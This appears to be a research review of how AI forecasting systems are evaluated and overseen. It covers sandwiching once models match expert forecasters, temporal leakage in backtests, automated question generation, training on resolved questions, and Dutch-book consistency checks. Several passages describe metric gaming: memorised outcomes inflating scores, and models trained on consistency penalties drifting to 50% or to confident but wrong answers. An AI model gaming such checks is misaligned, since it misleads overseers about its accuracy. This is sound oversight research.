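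Good Judgment maintains that its forecasters can tell when a market is wrong. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their forecasts for 16 races with Polymarket's prices, with no AI system taking part. The forecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat wins a still undecided race in Alaska. The forecasters had been more confident than the market about Democrats in several states that Democrats then won. A national swing affects many races at once, so the 16 results provide much less evidence than 16 independent tests would.

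According to the July post on Astral Codex Ten, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit set by irreducible uncertainty. On this view, the bots have caught up with the Pros and will now stop improving relative to them. The scores so far are consistent with both this plateau and further relative gains by the bots. Alexander thinks it should be clear within about two years which is happening.

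### What parity changes for oversight tests

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and in mid-2025 the Pros were still better forecasters than the bots. Researchers could have asked ordinary people to supervise a bot and used the Pros' forecasts as the answer key. With the best systems of late 2026, that answer key would penalize an overseer for siding with the model against the Pros, even when the model had noticed something the Pros had missed. Ordinary sandwiching no longer works here, at least on the kinds of questions used in these tournaments. Researchers can still score overseers once the questions resolve, but they no longer have a trustworthy reference on the day the forecasts are made.

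Overseers who are weaker than the model have become easy to find. The general public's median forecast once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025. Researchers no longer need to create a gap in ability by hiding a text from the judge or limiting reading time, as many debate and sandwiching experiments did. They can recruit members of the public and use each person's unaided forecasts to confirm that the model is better.

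Those forecasts have to be made without AI. Skilled forecasters now routinely use it to find information and check their analysis, so the human scores in these tournaments partly reflect what AI can do. If people forecast at home, a study meant to compare overseers with and without a model may instead compare overseers who have one model with overseers who have two.

Pros or superforecasters could also serve as overseers, but they would be supervising an equal. In that case a very simple rule does well. If the overseer's probability is *a*, the model's is *b* and the outcome is *y*, the Brier score of their average is

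((*a* + *b*)/2 − *y*)² = ½(*a* − *y*)² + ½(*b* − *y*)² − ¼(*a* − *b*)².

The first two terms on the right are the average of the two scores, and the last term is a bonus for disagreement. When the two forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts beats both of them unless they always agree. An expert overseer could therefore improve on the model by averaging, without reading its argument. A debate or other form of help has to beat the averaged forecast to show that it adds anything.

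Averaging the overseer's forecast with the model's soon stops helping when the overseer is weaker. In Ming's trial, people working alone scored 0.147 and the models scored 0.055. For the average to beat the models, the typical (root-mean-square) disagreement between a person and a model would have to be more than about 43 percentage points. The benchmark for most overseers is therefore the score they would get by copying the model's forecast.

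Dominus recommends that ForecastBench publish a "copier line", the score for repeating the market price given in the prompt. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 on the index without the market price, about as well as answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. An overseer's accuracy could likewise rise sharply with a model's help and still be lower than if the overseer had accepted the model's answer. An oversight study could therefore publish the score for repeating the model's forecast and, where overseers can look up a market, the score for repeating the market price.

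People and models that are equally accurate can also make the same mistakes. Alexander reports that top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A superforecaster checking a model's 5% forecast would have seen nothing wrong with it, and averaging their two forecasts would still have given 5%.

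## Replaying the past to avoid the wait

A developer who changes a forecasting system today may wait months to learn whether the change helped. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes this problem from the point of view of a company with a bot in live tournaments. A season has only a few hundred questions, and sports upsets and news cycles affect the scores. By the time results arrive, the news, the questions and the rival bots have all changed, and nobody can rerun last quarter with the old prompt.

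Backtesting avoids the wait by asking a model about something that was still unresolved on a past date. The developer chooses a model whose training data end before that date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives the example of asking, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The model may read only what was public before 1 July. The quarter was over by then, but the statistics office did not publish its estimate until 13 August. A developer who asks the question in September can score the answer immediately.

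FutureSearch's benchmark had 1,907 resolved questions when the company described it, each with tens of thousands of saved web pages. One pass takes hours and costs about $2,000. Every version of a system answers the same questions from the same pages, so the company can compare two versions question by question. This lets it separate the effect of the model from the effect of the software around it, which a live tournament could hardly do. For example, running GPT-5.5 inside its maker's agent software improved the score by 0.009 at four times the cost, while the same switch made no detectable difference to Claude Opus 4.8.

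Backtests seem to give roughly the same results as live forecasting. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) found this for the first edition of the benchmark. FutureSearch still treats live tournaments as the final test, because a team that keeps adjusting its system to one set of past questions may overfit to it.

### Search results from the future

The easiest way to supply only old documents is to put a date limit on an ordinary search engine, but this can still let later information through. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result, supposedly from 14 January, mentioned the prize.

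Even when search results include only pages that really are old, their order can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks old pages partly by what people later found important. For example, a search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous abroad only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common leakage is. They ran date-limited searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions and had a language model grade nearly 39,000 pages from Google. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some pages leaked because publishers had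 updated old articles or showed new headlines beside them, and others because they carried the wrong date. A few leaked through what they left out, such as a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

The effect on scores can be large. On 93 questions where the search had turned up the answer, a model had a Brier score of 0.244 with no documents and 0.242 with clean ones. The most revealing documents improved it to 0.108. The experiment left out the dozens of clean pages that would normally accompany the revealing ones, so an ordinary search might inflate scores less.

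Filtering out pages that leak the outcome can bias the remaining evidence. Suppose an article predicted that a candidate would lose, and the newspaper later added a line saying that the candidate had won. The filter discards the whole page, so the forecaster never sees a prediction that would have misled it, and it looks more accurate than it would have been at the time. Filters with access to the outcome are riskier still. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that screens both search snippets and full pages. According to Wang and colleagues, its filter has access to the outcome and once withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast had come true.

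Wang and colleagues use a reviewer model that sees neither the question nor the answer and checks only whether a page's text was public by the chosen date. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, including some legitimate ones whose date was unclear. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences: a date limit on searches, a model that looks for leaks, date limits on other tools, and a block on sites that would show how a question resolved.

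The safest remedy is an archive of pages saved before the chosen date. *FutureSim* (2026), for example, gives its forecasters 7.36 million news articles and no access to the web. The capture date is more reliable than the date printed on a page, because publishers can change the text without changing the date. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates most of its 18.8 million articles from information in the page itself and uses the capture date only as a fallback, which may let some later text through. Later events can also affect the order of search results. FutureSearch runs each query through a live search engine and keeps only the results for which it has a saved page, so it is exposed to this problem. Wang and colleagues avoid it by ranking pages using the archive alone.

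An archive can't contain everything a forecaster might have looked up, but the missing material seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. Wang and colleagues scored eight models on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models averaged 53.0 with no documents, 55.7 with an archive, and 56.4 with an archive plus screened web pages. The web pages helped most on technology, health and culture, where the best source is often a company's or regulator's own site.

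### Questions that give away their answers

A question's presence in a backtest can reveal its answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who sees the question in a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is no, since otherwise nobody could have scored it yet. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and in at least 10% of those in another dataset.

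Questions written afterwards from news reports have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless a body had been found there. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions and gave it no news. It got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would have got 50%. On questions that people wrote in advance for Metaculus, the same kind of model got 55%.

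Researchers can address the first flaw by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. They can address the second by writing questions from sources that predate the outcome. Wang and colleagues take scheduled events from calendars published before the chosen date and set numerical thresholds by a fixed rule, although they acknowledge that some of their 287 questions were written with the outcomes visible. Both remedies leave fewer usable questions.

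Selection can also distort comparisons between forecasters. Ye and colleagues removed events for which the betting market had already assigned a probability near 100% to the outcome that occurred. This excludes trivial questions, but it also removes the market's easiest successes while keeping every event where it assigned a high probability to the wrong outcome. The market still beat all twelve of their models, scoring 0.498 to the best model's 0.546 on a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, where lower is better. Because the filter worked against the market, the true gap may be wider.

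### What the model already knows

AI companies publish a training cut-off for most models, but mainly to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023. When they asked about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year, the model's answer was that there was no record of one. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit, but it may also have come from material added late in training.

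Testing only on events after a model's release is safer, but companies now release models sooner after the cut-off and replace them sooner, which leaves less time for events to happen and resolve. Most of the remaining questions have short horizons, and a continuously updated model could not be backtested at all.

Developers who can't wait have to look for signs of leakage. FutureSearch did this for Claude Opus 5, whose training data run to May 2026, about when the benchmark's questions were set. The model could not name the winner of that month's Kentucky Derby or Eurovision Song Contest, and its forecasts were not unusually confident. FutureSearch found no sign that it had learned any outcomes in training, but could not rule out that more recent training data had helped it search better.

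That kind of advantage is legitimate, but it is hard to tell apart from leakage. The usual test for leakage compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, instead compared five leading models' accuracy on earlier and later questions that all resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off. None of the models could have memorised an outcome, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions because their knowledge was fresher. An auditor would normally take that difference as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that a model that does equally well before and after its cut-off may still have benefited from leakage, and that no amount of extra data from the same backtest can show whether it did.

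A faint memory is enough to distort a score. Suppose that a model's honest forecast is *h*, the outcome is *y*, and memory pulls the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. The forecast becomes (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*, and its Brier score is

(1 − *w*)²(*h* − *y*)².

If a model would have forecast 0.40 without remembering the outcome, and the event happened, its Brier score should be 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the correct answer, to 0.70, the score falls to 0.09, a three-quarters reduction in measured error.

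To check that leakage has this kind of effect, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same text, except that one copy also saw documents stating the outcomes of some forecasting questions. A single document about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The two copies scored about the same on questions for which neither had seen such documents.

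Measuring leakage in a released model requires a baseline, such as forecasts that other models made before the events. GPT-5.5's advantage over such archived forecasts was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cut-off than just after, which suggests that it had learned some outcomes in training. A comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller figure, 0.034, which was not statistically significant. Tests of three other leading models found no sign of leakage at their cut-offs, but would probably have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05.

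### One election behind many questions

A set of several hundred questions can contain far less information than its size suggests, because many of the answers can depend on the same event. For someone forecasting American policy for 2025 in September 2024, a large share of the answers depended on the presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners, but a reckless one could assume that one candidate will win, answer every question accordingly, and get excellent scores half the time.

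Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that gives every event in a set either a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. Nobody knows which, so the honest forecast is 50% for each event, which gives an average logarithmic score of 0.69 (lower is better). A forecaster who always answers two-thirds scores 0.64 if that is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. If another forecaster always answers one-third, one of the two will beat the honest forecaster on any large set of questions. Developers who test dozens of systems and keep the one with the best score may therefore be choosing the one with the luckiest guess.

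Adding more questions from the same months doesn't help much. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate periods, with different starting dates as well as different resolution dates. This requires an archive for each period and a model whose training ended before the earliest period, so it works better for old models than for new ones. The 287 questions in Wang and colleagues' dataset all start on the same day.

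### Writing and resolving questions by machine

Backtests need a steady supply of new questions, because a question set becomes useless once companies train models on the period it covers. FutureSearch's system for writing questions, which produced the 1,499 described earlier, started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. AI agents turned these into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents then checked whether each was worth asking, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically, and about one in ten passed.

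The company's estimate that 96% of the questions were sound is based on a sample of 100, three of which an expert would have annulled. Forecasters who rated 149 of the questions were somewhat harsher, judging 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro then resolved the questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. They were correct about 95% of the time. The expert spent an average of 13 minutes per question. The agents had most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury had added five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no report of it and answered no, but few journalists read the list, so the lack of news reports was weak evidence.

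Stronger models generally scored better, which suggests that the questions reward skill.

| Forecasting model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 |

About 29% of the questions resolved "yes", so a forecaster who knew only that and always answered 29% would have scored about 0.21. Copies of Gemini 3 Pro also did most of the resolving, which may have inflated its lead. If it misread the same sources in both roles, its forecasts would sometimes have matched a wrong resolution.

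*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* used agents to write questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them the following January, which reduced the labour but not the wait. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released after the research for the questions was finished, was a partial exception. FutureSearch gave it GPT-5's saved notes and told it that the date was still October. FutureSearch now uses the same automation to add resolved questions to its backtesting benchmark.

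### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also use resolved questions to train a forecaster. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and training strengthens the reasoning that led to better scores. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on questions that ask for a name or a place, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025.

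They preferred such questions because yes-or-no outcomes make a noisy reward. If careful reasoning gets a yes-or-no question right 65% of the time and careless reasoning 50%, careful reasoning is only 1.3 times as likely to earn the reward, and training often reinforces careless reasoning that happened to be right. If the question asks for a name, careful reasoning might find it 20% of the time and careless reasoning 2%, which makes careful reasoning ten times as likely to earn the reward. Chance still affects which name turns out to be right, but careless guesses rarely benefit from it.

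To make the questions, one language model read about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025 and wrote three questions about each. A second model discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer, kept the best one per article and removed hints. Before this last step, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. The researchers also dropped questions with numerical answers or about older events, which left about 52,000 of the original 745,000. Training a model on unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting.

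The model gives one answer and a probability *q* that it is correct. A version of the Brier score, with higher numbers better, gives it 1 − (1 − *q*)² points if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. A model that believes its answer has a chance *p* of being right can expect

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*²

points, which is largest when *q* = *p* and then equals *p*². Honesty pays, but hard questions are hardly worth attempting. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an expected 0.01 points, barely more than no guess at all. Models trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every correct answer. The same guess is now worth 0.11, and because the extra point doesn't depend on *q*, the model still does best by stating its true confidence. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about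 4%.

The final model had 8 billion parameters. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a model fifteen times its size, although several larger models gave the right answer more often. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better. The training questions cost about $2,200 to make, far less than paying people to write them. Chandak and colleagues also report more consistent forecasts, but the gains in consistency given in their main text are several times as large as those in their appendix.

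A comparison of question types only partly supports the preference for open-ended questions. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised accuracy on similar questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, while training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions barely improved the model's score on those open-ended questions. However, open-ended training did not help with yes-or-no forecasts, so the final mix included 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no questions in the comparison also went back five years, and the model probably knew many of the outcomes already, which would make them weaker forecasting practice regardless of format.

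Training can also cause leakage. A model that has just been trained on the result of an election can easily "predict" who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model has then always been trained on events up to the day before, so it practises only short-range forecasting. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order.

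### People have no training cut-off

An oversight test needs an overseer as well as a forecaster, and a human overseer's knowledge can't be cut off at an earlier date the way a model's can. In December 2026, a person judging a forecast of that August's growth figures may remember the headline. Researchers could ask participants whether they know the outcome and exclude those who do, but some may have only a vague memory that the economy did well and mistake it for their own judgment. Excluding everyone who remembers would also leave mostly people who pay little attention to the subject.

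Obscure questions help, as long as participants can't look up the answers. But a good overseer checks sources, so researchers would have to give participants a frozen archive and make sure they used nothing else.

The adviser's memory is a problem even when the overseer doesn't know the outcome. A model that partly remembers it will give advice that looks like good judgment, and an overseer who follows that advice will score well. In a debate, the copy arguing for the true side might cite later developments without the judge or the researchers noticing. The researchers would then credit debate with an improvement that came from leakage.

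Backtesting is much easier when the overseer is a model, because researchers can choose an overseer and an adviser that both predate the events. They could then run thousands of debates in a day. The results may not carry over to people, since Carro and colleagues found that human and AI judges responded quite differently to the same kind of debate. Researchers could reasonably use model overseers on past questions to discard weak forms of help, then try the few that remain with people on questions that are still open.

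Judgments that people recorded before an event stay free of hindsight and can serve as a baseline for years, but they show only how people responded to the model advising them at the time. Researchers therefore have to repeat the human part of the test for each new model.

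## Checking forecasts for contradictions before they resolve

Evaluators can catch some forecasting errors without waiting for the outcome or backtesting on past events. If a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because the team can't win without getting through the group stage.

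Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general test on this idea for models whose answers people can't grade. The test needs a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers, both simple enough for people to verify. Whenever *P* holds among the questions, *Q* must hold among the true answers. A model *f* is consistent with the rule if, for all questions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on,

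*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

In the football example, *P* is the fact that a team must get through the group stage to win, and *Q* is the requirement that getting through be at least as likely as winning. One counterexample proves that the model is wrong somewhere but doesn't show where, and a model that passes every check may still be wrong.

Fluri and colleagues applied four such checks to forecasts by two OpenAI models of the time. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those scoring above 0.2 as strong.

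| Check | What must hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonic change | The number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall from one forecast year to the next | 42.0% | 16.0% |
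| Conditional probability | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The high rates in the last row come partly from the scoring. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as strong. For a negation pair to count as strong, the two probabilities have to add up to a total more than 20 percentage points away from 100%. Randomness doesn't explain most of the contradictions. When the researchers repeated the same question instead of rewording it, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations.

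### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Language models were poor forecasters in 2023, so their contradictions showed little about systems that outperform people. Chess engines had been superhuman for years. Fluri and colleagues therefore tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No human can grade these ratings, but even a beginner knows that some positions must have the same rating. For example, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

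Rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate.

Such failures were rare. Turning the board changed the rating by more than 0.5, a quarter of the scale, in 0.09% of 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns. Positions like these seldom occur in serious play. In 400,000 positions from real games, swapping White's and Black's pieces changed the rating by that much in fewer than one case in 10,000.

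Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to increase the contradiction found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did. At a failure rate of 0.09%, someone overseeing a strong system who ran 300 random checks would have about a three-in-four chance of finding no serious contradiction.

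### Measuring a contradiction in money

The 2023 scores were hard to compare because each check had its own scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a single measure, the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the forecasts.

Suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning when exactly one must win. If each probability is the price of a contract that pays 1 if that candidate wins, a trader can sell the model both contracts for 1.20, pay out 1.00 on the winner and keep 0.20 whoever wins. Economists call this sure profit arbitrage, and philosophers call the set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the stated numbers.

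In the measure that Paleka and colleagues use, prices move as the trader trades, following the same logarithmic rule as the replication markets. The trader chooses new prices *p* to make the worst-case profit as large as possible:

*V* = max over *p* of { min over *ω* of Σ ln[*p*ᵢ(*ω*) / *F*ᵢ(*ω*)] }.

Here *ω* runs over the logically possible outcomes, the sum runs over the questions, and *p*ᵢ(*ω*) and *F*ᵢ(*ω*) are the probabilities that the trader's price and the model's forecast assign to the outcome of question *i* under *ω*. With two candidates at 60% each, the trader does best by pushing both prices down to 0.50. Whoever wins, the trader's return is ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.18 on the winner and ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 on the loser, for a sure profit of about 0.04. This is less than 0.20 because each price falls as the trader sells.

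A model fails a check if *V* is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit available when it gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The same gap produces a larger *V* when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their *V* is 0.057. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of its negation checks.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

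Paleka and colleagues ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models, then compared the results with Brier scores on questions that had already resolved. They took 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 from news articles. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that *V* and the Brier score always rise together, so the least consistent forecasters are also the least accurate. The bottom row gives the correlation for a much cruder predictor, the models' error rates on MMLU, which is a set of exam questions used in early sandwiching experiments.

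| Predictor of the Brier score | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Checks on conditional probability did best, with a correlation of 0.92. Luck has probably inflated that figure, since it is the highest of 40 correlations for individual checks across two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency. But the same check did well on the news questions too. All ten checks together were only slightly better than MMLU on the first measure, though they reached 0.85 and 0.66 on the second. Much of the link may exist because better models do better at everything, as the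 researchers acknowledge. The sample was also small, with 14 forecasters on one set of questions and 12 on the other, and some were the same model with different instructions. With 12 forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one.

A test on newer models found a closer match. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, the last 60 daily returns of a stock. In separate chats, each model then estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges. In one bad case, the answers were 40.0% for a small loss, 38.3% for a small gain and 81.7% for either. The last figure should have been 78.3%, the sum of the first two.

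Their measure keeps prices fixed and limits the trader's total stake to 1, so two candidates at 60% would yield 0.10. The average sure profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 across models, while average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Even so, the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Differences in consistency were statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for differences in Brier score.

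The result may not carry over to questions about elections or wars, because daily stock returns are unusually hard to predict. A good forecast of them is little more than a count of how often past returns fell in each range, and a model that counts properly will be both consistent and about as accurate as anyone can be.

An overseer usually has only one model to question and wants to know which of its answers to distrust. The best evidence on this comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested seven recent models on invented cases. In one of them, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year, and each source may be careful or careless. The true probabilities follow from the stated facts, so luck can't affect the results. The chance of closure is 0.307. The chance that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the plant closes with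 probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it isn't. These numbers fit together:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each number in a separate chat and compared the model's direct answer with the weighted average of its other answers. The average gap between the two was under two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Direct answers with a large gap (more than about 12 points near the middle of the scale) were on average two to five times as far from the truth as those with a small one. As Potash notes, part of this is arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. An overseer can therefore infer from a large gap, in any subject, that at least one of the answers is well off.

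The gap between the direct answer and the weighted average doesn't show which one to believe. Where the gap was large, the weighted average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Rewording the question helps to separate contradictions that depend on the wording from those that don't. Most of GLM 5.3's depended on the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while many of Gemini's persisted. Longer reasoning made no detectable difference.

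Most of the simple checks in this study found no notable violations. All seven models typically gave probabilities that added up to within two points of 100% for an event and its opposite, or for a full set of alternatives. The models were notably inconsistent only on questions that required them to infer something unstated.

### One chat or many

Simple contradictions are still common on real forecasting questions, which are less tidy than Potash's cases. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 sets of related ForecastBench questions from June 2026. When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every pairing of model and check produced contradictions in more than half of the sets. When related questions were asked in a single chat, the share dropped to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. These weren't the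 strongest models available, and the rates don't show how large the contradictions were.

Andrews and Sarkar saw the same effect with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, whose contradictions almost disappeared when they asked it about all 14 ranges at once. An overseer should therefore ask each question in a separate chat. In a single chat, the model can fit each new answer to its earlier ones, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

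The overseer's own remarks can also make a model's forecasts more contradictory. Andrews and Sarkar added notes to the question that should have made no difference, such as a mention of a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes increased contradictions, by up to about tenfold. A note reporting a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% was among the worst. An overseer who mentions a hunch while questioning a model may therefore create the inconsistency that the check then detects.

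Dividing the work among several models is riskier still. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four AI specialists that each estimated the chance that the largest 2026 IPO by an American AI start-up would come from a different sector: infrastructure, model developers, applications or everything else. None of the specialists knew about the others, and their probabilities added up to 250%. Reading any one report alone would not have revealed the contradiction.

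### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

The obvious response to a contradiction is to adjust the forecasts until they agree. Moving inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent set is mathematically guaranteed to improve their total Brier score however the questions resolve, a result that Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, and Kotawala both state in some form. For example, if both candidates in a two-way race are at 60%, the total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whoever wins. Moving both to 50% lowers it to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

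The guarantee covers only the pair's combined score, and the gain of 0.02 is small. The score on the candidate who wins gets worse, from 0.16 to 0.25.

Paleka and colleagues tried a repair of this sort on GPT-4o-mini. Their program asked the model a question and some logically related ones, found the prices that an arbitrage trader would choose, and returned the adjusted forecast for the original question. Repeating the process up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve the results on other checks or the Brier score. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program kept the adjusted answer to only one question in each set.

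Kotawala repaired sets of forecasts assembled from different models, and Brier scores improved on negations, "A and B" questions and sets of exclusive alternatives. On "A or B" questions the improvement was only 0.0027 (*p* = 0.07), which Kotawala attributes to a few faulty resolutions that were inconsistent with how A and B had resolved. The theorem assumes that resolutions are logically consistent with each other, and if they aren't, repairing forecasts can make them worse.

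### Passing the checks without being right

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. A forecaster who is certain of something absurd also passes, as long as they are certain of everything that follows from it. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster convinced that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, who is perfectly consistent no matter how many questions they answer.

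Improvement on one check may not carry over to others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The risk is greater if developers train a model on the checks. Such training is attractive because the checks need no outcomes, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalising inconsistency during training. Dragonevskiy tested something similar on a small language model, using factual statements instead of forecasts. Training rewarded correct answers and penalised the profit a trader could make from contradictions. Contradictions between statements and their negations almost vanished, but in two of the four runs accuracy on a separate reasoning test fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that a model's probabilities could drift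 towards 50% for every statement, or the model could become confident in answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

The remedy was to also score the statements used in the checks against the truth where it was known. Eight of ten runs then met the study's standard for stability, and average accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained without a consistency penalty. For a forecaster, the known truths would come from resolved questions, so training on consistency reduces the need for outcomes but doesn't eliminate it.

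Dragonevskiy also found that a larger model looked almost perfectly consistent before any such training, mainly because most of its probabilities were near 0 or 1. Anyone who reports consistency should therefore also report how extreme the forecasts are.

Training on outcomes alone has mixed effects on consistency. Chandak and colleagues tested their trained forecaster on 3,000 checks that Paleka and colleagues had built from questions resolving by 2028. By the more modest figures in their appendix, arbitrage violations fell by 15% on average. Violations on "A and B" questions fell by 75%, while those on negations rose by 46%. Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) that common methods for improving calibration left logical violations unchanged, and that models were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of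 the time.

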